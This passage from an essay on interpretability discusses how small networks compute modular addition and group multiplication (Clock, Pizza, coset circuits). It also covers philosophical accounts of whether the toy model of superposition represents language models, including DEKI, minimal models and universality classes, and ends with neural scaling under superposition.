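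The network with ordinary attention used the method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues named the Clock. The other network used a method they named the Pizza. Because this second network attended equally to a and b, it could only average their embeddings, and this average is the midpoint between two points on the circle.

On the seven-hour clock face, the pairs that add up to 2 are 1 and 1, 0 and 2, 3 and 6, and 4 and 5. Their midpoints all lie on one line through the centre of the circle, though not all on the same side of the centre. Every other answer has its own line, so the disc divides into slices, and the network has to find the slice that contains the midpoint. It also has to treat the two sides of the centre alike, which it can do by taking absolute values, an easy computation for ReLU neurons.

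The Pizza method has a weakness. Its score for an answer is roughly

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

and the first factor depends on how far apart a and b are. Modulo 7 with k = 1, the right answer scores 0.90 for 5 + 4 but only 0.22 for 6 + 3, because 6 and 3 lie almost opposite each other and their midpoint is close to the centre, where all the slices meet. The Clock gives 1 in both cases. Extra frequencies help here too. With k = 3, the score for 6 + 3 is 0.62.

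Zhong and colleagues found this dependence on a − b in the network with equal attention but not in the other. When they cut the first network's embeddings down to one circle at a time, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in its scores. This network answered only 32.8% of questions correctly with one circle and 91.4% with three together, while the Clock network needed only three to answer every question correctly.

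The same test shows that a wrong explanation can still fit fairly well. The Clock formula is wrong for that network, yet it accounted for about 75% of the variation in the scores. The two formulas differ by a single factor, and a researcher who had thought of only the Clock formula might have taken the 75% as support for it.

Zhong and colleagues then trained many networks with attention between equal and ordinary. The networks with circular embeddings mostly used the Pizza method below a certain level of ordinary attention and the Clock method above it. This threshold was higher in wider networks, perhaps because extra width helps the neurons more than it helps attention. A modest change in design can therefore change the algorithm without changing accuracy.

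### From sums to shuffles

Two networks may use different algorithms and still share something more general. In interpretability, the universality hypothesis is the idea that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. Physicists use "universality" in a different sense. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) thought that if the hypothesis holds, findings from small models will carry over to the models people actually use. If it fails, they thought, researchers should put more effort into automated methods that can work on large models directly.

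They tested it on a broader family of tasks. Modular addition, which works like turning a clock hand, is an example of a group, a set of actions that can be carried out one after another and undone. The 120 ways of shuffling five objects form another group. Given two shuffles, the network had to name the single shuffle that has the same effect as performing both in order.

Chughtai and colleagues proposed one algorithm for all such tasks that uses mathematical representations. A representation assigns a square table of numbers to every action in the group, so that multiplying two tables gives the table for the combined action. The network looks up the tables for its two inputs, multiplies them, and gives the highest score to the answer whose table matches the product. For modular addition, the tables describe rotations and the algorithm reduces to the Clock.

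Each group has a fixed list of basic representations. In the main network trained on five-object shuffles, two of these representations accounted for 84.8% of the variation in the scores. One records whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, and the other, the standard representation, represents each shuffle as a four-by-four matrix. Deleting the standard representation of the combined shuffle from the neurons raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55.

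Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment with shuffles of five and six objects and came to a different conclusion. They agreed about the neurons that track whether a shuffle is even or odd, but found that almost all the neurons took only a few distinct values, which corresponded to ways of dividing the shuffles into equal-sized sets called cosets. For example, shuffles of five objects can be divided by where they put a particular object, which gives five sets of 24.

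In their account, one set of neurons tests whether the combined shuffle moves object 5 to place 1. The place where the first shuffle puts object 5 sets one number, which is −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4. The place from which the second shuffle moves an object to place 1 sets another number, from the same list with the signs reversed. The two numbers add up to zero exactly when the places match. For example, if the first shuffle moves object 5 to place 3 and the second moves the object in place 3 to place 1, both numbers are zero. If the second shuffle instead moves the object in place 4 to place 1, the total is −2.

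A ReLU would also turn −2 into zero, so the network needs another neuron with all the signs reversed. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pairing of an object with a place, are enough to identify any shuffle of five objects without multiplying any tables.

Some of the evidence fits both accounts. Any number that depends only on where a shuffle puts one object can be written as a constant plus entries from the standard representation, so a network that sorts shuffles in this way will contain that representation even if it never multiplies two tables. Under either account, deleting the standard representation would destroy the network's performance.

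The accounts differ over what the neurons do, and the evidence for multiplication was weaker on this point. The combined shuffle accounted for only 11.3% of the variation in the neurons assigned to the standard representation, and the two separate inputs accounted for most of the rest. Chughtai and colleagues suggested that the remaining unexplained part, about 12%, was a side effect of multiplying with ReLUs, but they had worked out how ReLUs could multiply in only the simplest case, where each table is a single number. The coset account is easier to test because it specifies a neuron's arithmetic in more detail.

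Stander and colleagues also concluded that, even in such a simple setting, "it is incredibly difficult to do interpretability research and be confident about one's conclusions". The two teams disagreed about the algorithm even though both could see every weight, knew the correct output for every input and had nearly identical networks.

### One algorithm behind the variants?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that the Clock, the Pizza and the coset circuits are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. This procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 4 when divided by 5. Each remainder narrows the answer to a small set,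 and only one number belongs to both sets.

This works for 15 because 15 = 3 × 5. A prime has no such factors, so McCracken and colleagues proposed an approximate version, in which each frequency narrows the answer to a set of numbers that lie close together on its circle. In the worked example of 5 + 4 modulo 7, the candidates with positive scores are 1, 2 and 3 at k = 1 and 0, 2 and 4 at k = 3, so only 2 is in both sets.

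The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. For a modulus of 113, a formula in the paper implies that with four randomly chosen frequencies, there is at least a 50% chance that the right answer outscores every wrong one by more than a tenth of the maximum score. Nanda and colleagues had found between three and five frequencies across five runs with their main design. When McCracken and colleagues measured the number of frequencies over a wide range of moduli, it grew roughly logarithmically.

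They trained networks with one to four layers, with and without attention, and replaced the neurons with sine waves fitted to their activity, usually without loss of accuracy. When the modulus was 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that sort the numbers exactly. In transformers with more than one layer, the team had to add more complicated waves to the simple ones to fit the later layers. Networks with a single layer of neurons and no trained embeddings used all the available frequencies. The team could not explain why adding either trained embeddings or another layer reduces the number to a handful.

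McCracken and colleagues unify the Clock and the Pizza by leaving out some of their differences. They compare their procedure to a textbook search algorithm, which programmers can implement with different data structures. The Clock and the Pizza both narrow down the answer frequency by frequency, and at that level they are the same. But a Pizza restricted to one circle, unlike a Clock, fails on pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other. Someone who wants to predict which questions a damaged network will get wrong still has to know which of the two it uses.

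The claim also covers groups that the experiments did not test. McCracken and colleagues studied addition and relied on Stander and colleagues for shuffles. These are extremes, since addition modulo a prime has the least internal structure of any group and every finite group can be found inside a group of shuffles. McCracken and colleagues conjectured that the claim also holds for the groups in between.

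### What changes from one run to the next

Nanda and colleagues' explanation of their network is about as well supported as any in the field, because it covers the embeddings, the attention heads, most of the neurons and the final scores. They then trained four more networks from different random starting weights. All four used rotation, and deleting their main frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11. But the frequencies differed between networks. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, for example, and another used 40, 44 and 53. All five runs finished memorising after about 1,400 epochs, but the later jump came at different times.

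Two networks that use different frequencies can run the same algorithm with the numbers relabelled. Multiplying every number by the same constant modulo 113 keeps all correct sums correct but changes the frequency of each wave. Nothing in the task favours a particular frequency, so the choice depends on accidents such as the starting weights.

Shuffles are different, because no relabelling of the objects turns one basic representation into another. When Chughtai and colleagues trained 50 networks on five-object shuffles, most learned the even-or-odd representation and the standard one. Others learned representations with larger tables, and the networks also differed in how many representations they learned. The team concluded that the networks all draw on one family of circuits, but that it is partly arbitrary which of those circuits a given network learns. Stander and colleagues later disputed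 the team's description of the circuits, but even if they are right, the networks still varied between runs.

A single explanation is harder to defend when the set-up changes. Nanda and colleagues reported that every network that generalised under weight decay used some version of rotation, including those with two layers, but the formula fitted some networks better than others. In one network trained on 80% of the questions, it accounted for only 64% of the variation in the scores, although it did much better on the neurons. Given the Pizza result, 64% is weak evidence for the Clock in particular.

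Zhong and colleagues found circular embeddings in only about 34% of their successful one-layer networks and 6% of their successful four-layer networks. The sample covered the whole range between equal and ordinary attention, and the team used a strict definition of a circle, so these figures do not show how often an ordinary transformer departs from the Clock. But most of the networks did not fit either of the two algorithms that the paper explains, and the team gave only preliminary findings about what those networks did instead. McCracken and colleagues found sine waves in the neurons of networks at both ends of the attention range, so an irregular embedding may not always mean a different algorithm.

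The published explanation is a good guide to the method a retrained network will use if only the random starting weights change, but not to the frequencies or the timing. If the attention, the depth or the group also changes, a researcher has to examine the new network's internals to find out which method it uses.

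## What the toy model of superposition represents

The features in the toy model of superposition are invented stand-ins for real ones, so we can learn little from its results about anything beyond the model itself until someone decides what the model represents.

### Three possible targets

Elhage and colleagues suggested several things the toy model could represent. One is a layer of a real network, since they wanted to understand the neurons of larger networks that people use. Another is neural networks in general, since they presented their work as a direct demonstration that superposition occurs in artificial neural networks. They also described the input list x as the activations of an imagined larger network, whose features are "perfectly aligned with neurons". On that description, the inputs stand for the larger network, and the hidden layer stands for a smaller one that imitates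 it imperfectly.

"Toy Models of Superposition" mostly relies on a working definition of a feature that refers to the imagined network, in which a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would devote a neuron. The paper suggests that real networks noisily simulate such larger networks, with the same features but added interference.

The choice of target changes which claims are accurate:

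| Claim | Neural networks in general | A layer of a language model | The imagined larger network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature has its own neuron | True of some networks | Seems to be rare | True by definition |
| There are more features than dimensions | True of some networks | Plausible, but nobody has a verified list of features to count | False by definition |
| Groups of five features form pentagons | True of some toy networks | Unknown | False by definition |

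The toy model is itself a neural network, so its results are enough to show that something is true of some neural networks. A claim about most neural networks, or about a particular language model, needs more evidence.

According to *What are General Models About*, philosophers routinely use a single label, such as "general", "minimal" or "toy", for models that scientists use in quite different ways. Schelling's model, for instance, can be valuable as a possible explanation of segregation without showing how actual cities became segregated. The label "toy model of superposition" is similarly incomplete, since it names a phenomenon but not the system in which the phenomenon is supposed to occur.

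### Similarity and the features that count

Resemblance alone does not make a model represent its target. Any two objects are alike in some respect, and a ship resembles its scale model as much as the model resembles the ship, but the ship does not represent the model. The philosopher Ronald Giere therefore included the user in his account of representation. On his view, scientists use a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, typically by proposing that the two are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees. If the proposal is false, the model misrepresents its target.

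Michael Weisberg made the idea of similarity more exact, drawing on work by the psychologist Amos Tversky. The modeller decides which features matter for the purpose at hand and gives each a weight. In simplified form,

similarity = weight of shared features / (weight of shared features + weight of unshared features)

Giere and Weisberg did not develop their accounts for neural networks, so applying them to superposition requires some invention. Suppose a researcher compares the toy model with a layer of a language model on six points. Both systems learn their weights by reducing an error, have fewer dimensions than useful features to represent, and use a nonlinear function that can suppress weak signals. They differ on the other three points: their tasks are different, and the toy model's features, unlike the language model's, are usually all equally rare and usually occur independently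 of one another.

If the researcher wants to know whether features share dimensions at all, the shared points might each deserve a weight of 3 and the others a weight of 1, which gives a similarity of 9/12, or 0.75. If the researcher wants to know what shapes the features form, how often features occur and which ones occur together matter much more. Giving those two points a weight of 4 and the rest a weight of 1 reduces the similarity to 3/12, or 0.25. The weights are made up, but they show that the same network can be a good model for one question and a poor one for another.

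The comparison also omits sparsity, the most important factor, which Elhage and colleagues had not measured in real networks. With a weight of 6, sparsity would raise the first score to 0.83 if real features are sparse enough and lower it to 0.5 if they are not. A researcher can therefore use a similarity account to identify what to measure, but not to settle whether the toy model is accurate. One of the listed similarities is also uncertain, because the claim that a language model's layer has fewer dimensions than features is part of the superposition hypothesis.

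### From the toy to its target in four steps

Scientists often depend on differences between a model and its target. Suppose engineers want to measure the resistance a ship meets at 10 knots, using a model one-hundredth of its length. Towing the model at 10 knots would produce the wrong pattern of waves. William Froude, a nineteenth-century engineer, found that the patterns match when the speeds differ by the square root of the ratio of the lengths. Here that is √(1/100), or 1/10, so the engineers should tow the model at 1 knot. They then multiply the model's wave resistance by a million, because the ship is 100 times as long, wide and deep and so displaces a million times as much water. They calculate friction separately. The model does resemble the ship in the shape of its waves, but the engineers couldn't work out the factor of a million from that resemblance alone.

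Frigg and Nguyen (2018), in *The turn of the valve*, proposed an account of representation that allows for such conversions. They call it DEKI, after denotation, exemplification, keying up and imputation. One of their examples is the Phillips–Newlyn machine, a hydraulic model of an economy in which flowing water stands for money. Anyone who uses a toy neural network as a model has to supply the same four elements, although Frigg and Nguyen did not design the account for such networks.

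Denotation is the relation between a name and the thing it names. A model denotes its target when people use it to refer to that target, and parts of the model can denote parts of the target. If the target is a layer of a language model, the toy's hidden values h denote the layer's activations, column i of W denotes a feature's direction, and xᵢ denotes how strongly that feature is present. If the target is the imagined larger network, there may be nothing to denote, because nobody has built it. The toy model would then be like a picture of a unicorn, which is recognisably a unicorn picture though it depicts no actual animal.

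Some philosophers reject this condition. Sartori's *Smugglers of reference* examines an account by Khalifa, Millson and Risjord that does without denotation and that they prefer to DEKI. Even on their view, researchers would need to specify which networks a claim is about before they could check it.

Exemplification determines which of the model's properties matter. A paint card exemplifies a shade of blue because it has that colour and customers use it to refer to the colour. The card also has a weight, but it doesn't exemplify that weight because customers don't use the card to refer to it. Similarly, we learn nothing about language models from the toy model's particular number of inputs or its random starting weights. The toy model exemplifies storing more features than there are dimensions, sharing dimensions more as features become rarer, and using a ReLU and negative biases to remove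 weak interference. The pentagon is harder to classify because Elhage and colleagues displayed it prominently despite their doubts about how far the geometry carries over.

The key converts exemplified properties into claims about the target. Nguyen and Frigg, in *Unlocking Limits*, describe keys as a systematic way to do this and argue that they allow an idealized model to represent its target accurately. For the ship, the key consists of Froude's rules. The nearest equivalent for superposition is a rule that Elhage and colleagues found in the toy model. When features are identical and far outnumber the dimensions, doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns. If 30 dimensions hold 60 features at some level of sparsity, 300 should hold 600.

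Extending this rule to a language model would require an estimate of how sparse the model's features are and a reason to think that features of very different frequency and importance follow the same rule. The toy model provides neither. Researchers can instead use a looser key, which converts "these features shared dimensions once they became rare" into "rare features tend to share dimensions within a layer". This key keeps the direction of the effect but not the numbers.

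Imputation, the last step, is ascribing the converted property to the target, which may not have it. The four conditions explain what it takes for a model to represent something, but researchers have to study the target to find out whether the resulting claim is true.

### What a pentagon stands for

Five points in a plane cannot be a literal picture of a layer with thousands of dimensions, so the pentagon clearly needs a key. At least four seem reasonable:

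- Language models contain groups of five features that lie in a plane, spaced 72 degrees apart.
- They contain such groups, but in distorted form, because some features are more common or more important than others.
- Their features fall into small groups, with interference inside each group and little between groups.
- Features that share dimensions tend to be arranged in ways that limit harmful interference, with no characteristic shape.

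Different observations would count against each of these readings. On the literal reading, each feature's direction should have an overlap of about 0.31 with two others in its group (the cosine of 72 degrees) and −0.81 with the remaining two (the cosine of 144 degrees), ignoring small adjustments to their lengths. On the last reading, the toy model might still be accurate even if a researcher found no pentagons.

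Elhage and colleagues did not choose among these readings. They expected features in real networks to be unequal, and said they were far from a comprehensive theory of superposition among such features. They found it promising that a pentagon stretches before it breaks up, which favours the reading in terms of distorted shapes. Larger arrangements tend to combine smaller shapes at right angles, which favours the reading in terms of small groups. Without an agreed key, it isn't clear what it would mean for the toy model to be right or wrong about the geometry of a language model.

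### Whether a free choice of key makes accuracy cheap

Nguyen argues that an accurate model does not have to resemble its target, and that idealized models may distort their targets without misrepresenting them. A colour negative of a photograph, for example, has all the wrong colours, but a viewer who knows how to invert them can learn the same things from it as from an ordinary print.

He interprets Schelling's model in a similar way. On the grid, agents with a particular preference inevitably end up segregated. The interpreter converts this into the claim that a city whose residents weakly prefer similar neighbours is susceptible to segregation. The claim is less precise than the result on the grid, because it replaces an exact rule about neighbours with a weak preference and an inevitable result with a susceptibility. But it applies to many cities and may well be true of them.

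The toy model of superposition can be treated the same way. A key like Nguyen's would yield the claim that a layer is susceptible to superposition if it has a suitable nonlinearity and too few dimensions for many rare but useful features. No sensible key would imply that the strengths of a language model's features are spread as evenly as the toy model's. The claim about superposition could be accurate even if almost every detail of the toy model is wrong.

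The worry is that an interpreter could make any model accurate by choosing a convenient key. One could adopt a key that converts "the features form a pentagon" into "GPT-3 had 175 billion weights". The toy model would then yield a true claim about a language model, but nobody could have learned that claim from the pentagon. A subtler version of the problem arises when researchers loosen the key each time a prediction fails. They might first predict pentagons, then accept distorted pentagons, and finally accept any structure at all.

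Defenders of the DEKI account can reply that modellers can't choose any key they like, because a key depends on the theories, methods and purposes of a scientific field. Froude based his key on experiments. He dragged planks with different surfaces through a tank to learn how friction works, and he observed how wave resistance changes with a hull's size. An engineer who made up different rules would install the wrong engines. The DEKI account doesn't specify the key because scientists have to work it out.

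This reply is convincing for ships, but interpretability researchers have not yet done the equivalent of Froude's work for superposition. They can still rule out the worst keys by choosing the key before examining the target and by requiring the resulting claim to depend on how the toy model behaved. The claim about susceptibility meets the second requirement, because the same key would have given the opposite answer if the ReLU network had dropped the extra features, as the linear one did. The claim about GPT-3's size does not, because no result in the toy model would have changed it.

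A claim about susceptibility is still hard to refute, since a susceptible layer may have no superposition, just as a susceptible city may remain mixed. Comparative claims are easier to refute. When Elhage and colleagues made one of the pentagon's features more common, the others moved away from it. The corresponding claim about a language model is that, among equally important features, the more common ones overlap less with others.

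### Useful without representing anything

Another response is to deny that a toy model has to represent anything. In *Talk about toy models* (2017), Luczak distinguishes toy models from approximations and idealizations, and argues that they can serve important purposes without representing anything. His example is the Kac ring, which the mathematician Mark Kac introduced in 1959 to study an old puzzle in physics. Two gases that have mixed do not separate again, even though the laws that govern their molecules also allow the reverse process. In 1872, Ludwig Boltzmann explained this one-way behaviour using the assumption that molecules about to collide have unrelated velocities.

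The ring has N sites, each holding a black or white ball, and A of the sites are active. At every step, each ball moves one place round the ring, and a ball that leaves an active site changes colour. The equivalent of Boltzmann's assumption is that a ball's colour is unrelated to whether its site is active. If so, the proportion of white balls minus the proportion of black ones, Δ, changes according to

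Δ(t) = (1 − 2A/N)ᵗ Δ(0)

*The Kac Ring or the Art of Making Idealisations* (Jebeile, 2020) describes a ring with 25 sites, nine of them active. If all the balls start white, the formula gives 0.28 after one step, 0.08 after two and 0.02 after three, so the colours should even out and stay that way. But in 50 steps each ball passes every site twice and changes colour 18 times, so the whole ring is white again. The assumption therefore cannot hold exactly, although it describes the average behaviour of large rings well over periods much shorter than a full cycle.

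The ring is useful for testing a piece of reasoning, even though no gas consists of balls on a ring. The toy model of superposition can be used the same way. Experience with linear networks suggests that storing more features than dimensions never helps, but the ReLU network shows that this isn't true of neural networks in general. This result requires no key and no resemblance to a language model. It removes one objection to the superposition hypothesis, but it cannot show that superposition occurs in any language model.

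Jebeile disagrees with the non-representational reading of the Kac ring, arguing that each of Kac's idealizations helps the ring to represent general properties of irreversible behaviour. Elhage and colleagues also meant the toy model of superposition to represent something, since they intended its synthetic data to simulate properties that they believed real features have. A researcher can ignore that aim and use the network only to test an argument. Sartori's *Representation and Artefactualism* addresses a wider version of this dispute. It responds to artefactualism, a broad school of thought that criticises the representational approach to scientific models in general.

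### Networks as models and models of networks

A neural network can itself be a scientific model, which raises the same questions about representation. The philosopher Emily Sullivan considers a network that identifies melanoma in photographs of skin. The network receives each photograph as colour values for 299 by 299 pixels, and its calculations look nothing like the biology of a mole, so on a similarity account it may fail to represent the disease. Sullivan argues that such networks work like toy models and that Nguyen's approach applies to them too. An interpretability method has to convert the network's weights into recognisable features, such as differences in pigment. A further interpretation then converts the network's reliance on those features into a claim that they may indicate melanoma.

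Readers who reject this view of representation can still accept her other argument, that a highly idealized model can be useful by suggesting possibilities. Most of these networks, like many toy models, show only how something might be until outside evidence connects them to the world.

Sullivan's target is melanoma, whereas Elhage and colleagues used a small network to study other networks. But their toy model affects how researchers get from the melanoma network's weights to recognisable features. Sparse autoencoders look for more features than a layer has neurons, which makes sense if the layer uses superposition. If the melanoma network stores information in some other way, the method could produce misleading features, and the medical claims based on them might also be wrong.

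The surrogate models that Páez discusses include short lists of rules and small decision trees, which show non-experts how an opaque system tends to turn inputs into outputs. He points out that in the sciences, a toy model and a detailed model usually share a target in the world. A surrogate's target is instead the opaque model, whose statistical correlations it is meant to approximate in simpler terms. These surrogates also require inputs that people can interpret, such as a person's age or income.

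Like a surrogate, the toy model of superposition can have another network as its target, but nobody fitted it to any network's outputs. A researcher can score a surrogate by how often it agrees with the original. If a decision tree matches a bank's network on 920 of 1,000 loan applications, its score is 92%. The toy model has no such score because its inputs are synthetic and no language model has a matching set of outputs.

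Agreement in outputs would not show that a surrogate works the same way as the network it stands for. The Clock and Pizza networks gave the same correct answers to every sum by different methods, so a surrogate that matched those answers perfectly would not reveal which method either network used. The toy model is about how a network stores information, so researchers would have to test it against the internals of a real network. They could estimate how common and how important a layer's features are, use the toy model to predict which features overlap, and compare the prediction with the features' directions in that layer.

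## Minimal models and universality classes

Researchers would not need to compare a toy model with a language model point by point if they could show that the differences between the two do not matter. Philosophers describe two ways of showing this, which are easy to confuse because both involve what are called "minimal models". In one tradition, a minimal model explains a phenomenon because it keeps only the factors that make a difference to that phenomenon. In the other, it explains because it belongs to the same universality class as its target. A universality class is a set of systems that differ in detail but show the same large-scale behaviour. Reutlinger and colleagues accept that some toy models are minimal models but argue that others are not.

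### Keeping only what makes a difference

Michael Strevens offers a procedure for finding the core causal factors that Weisberg's minimalist idealization keeps. The modeller starts with a description of the causes that is detailed enough to imply the phenomenon, then removes details or makes them less specific as long as the description still implies it. The factors that remain are the ones that make a difference to the phenomenon. If a stone breaks a window, for example, the description can omit the stone's colour and replace its exact weight with a range of weights.

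On this view, a model's false assumptions also indicate which factors are irrelevant. For example, the derivation of Boyle's law leaves out collisions between molecules, which indicates that they are irrelevant at low pressure. The toy model of superposition assumes that feature strengths are evenly spread, and by the same logic this would indicate that their distribution is irrelevant.

Sufficiently rare features share a dimension whatever the distribution of their strengths, but the distribution greatly affects how rare they have to be. Suppose every active feature had a strength of exactly 1. In the two-feature network with importances of 1 and 0.1, dropping the less important feature would give an expected loss of 0.1p, where p is the density, and storing the two as opposites would give 1.1p². The second loss is smaller when the density is below about 0.09, half the threshold of 0.18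 for evenly spread strengths.

Other parts of the toy model cannot be removed without changing the result. Without the ReLU, or with features that are always present, the network stores only as many features as it has dimensions. Under Strevens's procedure, we would therefore keep the sparsity, some kind of nonlinearity, and the condition that there are fewer dimensions than features.

These factors make a difference in the toy model, but they may not be the ones that matter in a language model. Physicists can put collisions back into their theory of gases and confirm that Boyle's law barely changes at low pressure. Researchers can't do the same check on the toy model, because if they added dozens of layers and trained it on a large body of English text, they could no longer trace what it does. If neurons in a language model are polysemantic mainly for the "incidental" reasons that Lecomte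 and colleagues described, the toy model includes the wrong factors.

In *Universality and Modeling Limiting Behaviors*, Rice observes that most justifications for explaining things with idealized models require the model to be accurate about the causes that make a difference, and the distorted features to be irrelevant. He argues that an idealized model can instead be justified by being in the same universality class as its target system.

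### How a caricature can behave like a fluid

Batterman and Rice (2014) argue in *Minimal Model Explanations* that some models explain real systems despite having almost nothing in common with them. Their main example is the lattice gas, a computer model in which particles move along the lines of a hexagonal grid and follow a simple updating rule. Water molecules don't move this way, yet when physicists average the particles' motion over many grid points, the results match many large-scale features of real fluids. In a pipe, for instance, the momentum is greatest in the middle and falls towards the walls along a parabola, as it does in a smoothly flowing liquid.

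The lattice gas shares three properties with real fluids. Its particles interact only with near neighbours (locality), the rules preserve quantities such as momentum (conservation), and the grid has enough symmetry. Batterman and Rice think listing these properties explains little. A full explanation also has to show why the phenomenon requires them, why every other detail is irrelevant, and why such different systems share them.

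Physicists answer these questions with a method called the renormalization group. They imagine a space of possible systems and apply a transformation that replaces each small block of a system with a kind of average. Repeating the transformation removes more and more detail. Systems that arrive at the same end point, which further repetitions leave unchanged, form a universality class.

Coins and dice illustrate the idea. Suppose a coin scores +1 for heads and −1 for tails. The transformation adds two independent scores and divides by √2, which keeps the spread the same. After one round the possible scores are about −1.41, 0 and 1.41, and after many rounds their distribution approaches the bell curve. A die, fair or loaded, approaches the same curve if its scores are first shifted and rescaled to the same average and spread. Loading doesn't change the result because each round divides the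 lopsidedness of the distribution by √2. Some distributions fall outside the class because they produce extreme values so often that their spread is infinite, and these never settle into a bell curve.

Batterman (2017), in *Universality and RG Explanations*, treats universality as a kind of stability, in which large-scale behaviour survives changes to microscopic detail. His paradigm case is the behaviour of matter near a critical temperature. Just below its critical temperature T꜀, a fluid can exist as both liquid and vapour, and the difference between their densities shrinks in proportion to (T꜀ − T)^β as the temperature T rises. The exponent β is about 0.33 for fluids made of quite different molecules, and the magnetization of some magnets disappears with the same exponent. A claim of universality covers only some of a system's behaviours, however. The critical temperature itself varies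 from one substance to another and has to be measured for each fluid.

### Whether the model or the class does the explaining

In *On "Minimal Model Explanations"*, Marc Lange (2015) raises three objections to this account. One is that it cannot account for an asymmetry in explanation. If the lattice gas can explain the behaviour of water because both belong to the same universality class, then water should also be able to explain the behaviour of the lattice gas, but scientists do not explain simple models by appealing to messy real systems.

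McKenna, in *Marc Lange on Minimal Model Explanations*, replies that neither system explains the other. Scientists want to know why so many different systems behave alike, and showing that their differences are irrelevant answers that question. This removes the asymmetry but gives the model a smaller role. Until someone shows this, the lattice gas is just another system with the same behaviour, and its success might be a coincidence.

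Lange also argues that the account reduces to the view that Batterman and Rice reject, on which a model explains by sharing features with its target. The transformation carries all members of a class to the same end point, and that is itself a feature they share. McKenna denies that the account reduces to this view. The dispute matters for a general theory of explanation, but much less to someone deciding whether to trust a model. Someone still has to show that the target belongs to the class, whether or not membership counts as a shared feature.

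Lange's remaining objection is that if a symmetry explains how a fluid behaves, the explanation is not incomplete merely because it leaves open why the fluid has that symmetry. He is right about explanations that start from well-established facts about the target, but McKenna's answer is convincing for caricatures. Scientists can use the lattice gas to calculate and predict without knowing why it works, but until they know, they cannot tell how far its resemblance to real fluids extends.

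Roberto Fumagalli is more sceptical. *No Learning from Minimal Models* (Fumagalli 2015) argues that nobody can learn about a real target from a minimal model without adding information or assumptions about the target. Participants in the debate he joined use "minimal" more strictly than Strevens or Batterman and Rice do. Fumagalli's *Minimal Models, Minimal Results* explains that such a model does not resemble the world, is not constrained by natural laws, and does not isolate any real factor. He maintains that these models cannot justify claims about what is objectively possible for real targets, but he allows that other kinds of highly idealized models may help.

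The toy model of superposition is not minimal in this strict sense, because it is a trained neural network. Fumagalli's demand for information about the target still applies to it, and a defender of universality classes can accept that demand. We can apply a proof about a class to water only if we have reason to believe that water conserves momentum and that its molecules interact locally. Physicists had excellent evidence for both before anyone built a lattice gas. For language models, the corresponding evidence would be about how often features occur and how the layers read them.

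### An argument for superposition, and its weak premise

Batterman and Rice did not write about neural networks, but their account suggests an argument that a researcher might make:

- The toy network and a language model show the same behaviour.
- The details in which they differ are irrelevant to that behaviour.
- Therefore the toy network explains the behaviour in both.

Given McKenna's reply to Lange, the conclusion needs correcting. If the premises are true, the demonstration that the details are irrelevant explains why the toy network and the language model behave alike. The toy network makes the behaviour easy to study, but it has no special role in explaining what the language model does.

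Whether both networks show the same behaviour is also uncertain. The behaviour cannot simply be "storing more features than dimensions", because nobody has a verified list of a language model's features. If it is "having polysemantic neurons", both networks show it, but perhaps for different reasons.

The argument depends mostly on the claim of irrelevance, and researchers can test part of it by changing one detail of the toy network at a time. One such detail is the activation function, which is a ReLU in the toy network and a smoother function in GPT-2. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, repeated some of the experiments and reported, in a comment on the paper by Elhage and colleagues, that the phase diagrams differ from one activation function to another. These diagrams show, for each combination of sparsity and importance, whether the network drops a feature, makes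 it share a dimension or gives it one to itself.

The two-feature network shows how much the choice of nonlinearity can matter. Suppose the final step takes the absolute value of each output instead of applying the ReLU. If the network stores two features in opposite directions and only the first is active, with a strength of 0.7, the outputs are 0.7 and 0.7. The ReLU would have set the second to zero. When the features are equally important and seldom active together, storing them in opposite directions then gives about twice the loss of dropping one of them. A nonlinearity therefore makes this arrangement worthwhile only if it suppresses the interference.

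Adding a constant bias also changes which arrangements are best. Without one, the best arrangement for two common features of similar importance is the shared direction that McGrath found. At a density of 0.8 and equal importance, this arrangement has a loss of 0.107, compared with 0.213 for opposites and 0.267 for dropping a feature. With a bias, the network can output the dropped feature's average value, 0.4, which lowers the loss from dropping it to 0.107. The shared direction then has no advantage over dropping a feature.

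The phase diagram is a poor candidate for universal behaviour because it changes with the activation function, the bias and the distribution of feature strengths. A weaker claim is that some features share dimensions when features are rare enough and the network can suppress weak interference. This claim has held under more changes, including when Elhage and colleagues varied the features' frequencies and the task.

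Finding that the toy network's result survives a handful of changes is still weaker evidence than physicists have for the lattice gas. Their theory separates relevant details from irrelevant ones, including details nobody has tried to vary. An experiment on the toy network covers only the details someone has varied, and nobody can vary the network's depth or task all the way to those of a language model.

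### A law for how loss falls with width

The best evidence for a universality argument concerns a different behaviour, neural scaling. Language models make smaller errors as they grow, and over a wide range the decline follows a regular curve, known as a neural scaling law. Liu, Liu and Gore used a version of the toy model of superposition to investigate why in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025).

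They kept the basic network but gave its features unequal frequencies. Feature i was present with probability pᵢ and, when present, had a random strength between 0 and 2. In the main series of experiments, pᵢ was proportional to 1/i^α, so a larger α means a steeper drop from common features to rare ones. They held the number of features n fixed, varied the number of dimensions m (the network's width), and measured how quickly the loss fell as m increased. If the loss is proportional to 1/m^αₘ, an exponent αₘ of 1 means doubling the width halves the loss.

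They also varied the amount of superposition without changing the data. Ordinary weight decay of 0.1 produced weak superposition, in which the network stored roughly as many features as it had dimensions and left out the rest. For strong superposition, they replaced weight decay with a rule that pulls the length of every feature's vector towards 1. The network then stored all the features, with overlaps between their vectors.

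Under weak superposition, the loss comes mainly from ignored features. When an ignored feature occurs, the error is its squared strength, which averages 4/3 for strengths spread evenly between 0 and 2. The total loss is therefore about 4/3 times the sum of the ignored features' frequencies. If the network stores exactly the m most common features, the frequencies follow a power law with exponent α above 1, and n is much larger than m, that sum shrinks in proportion to 1/m^(α−1). The loss exponent therefore depends directly on the data, and the loss does not follow a power law if the frequencies do not.

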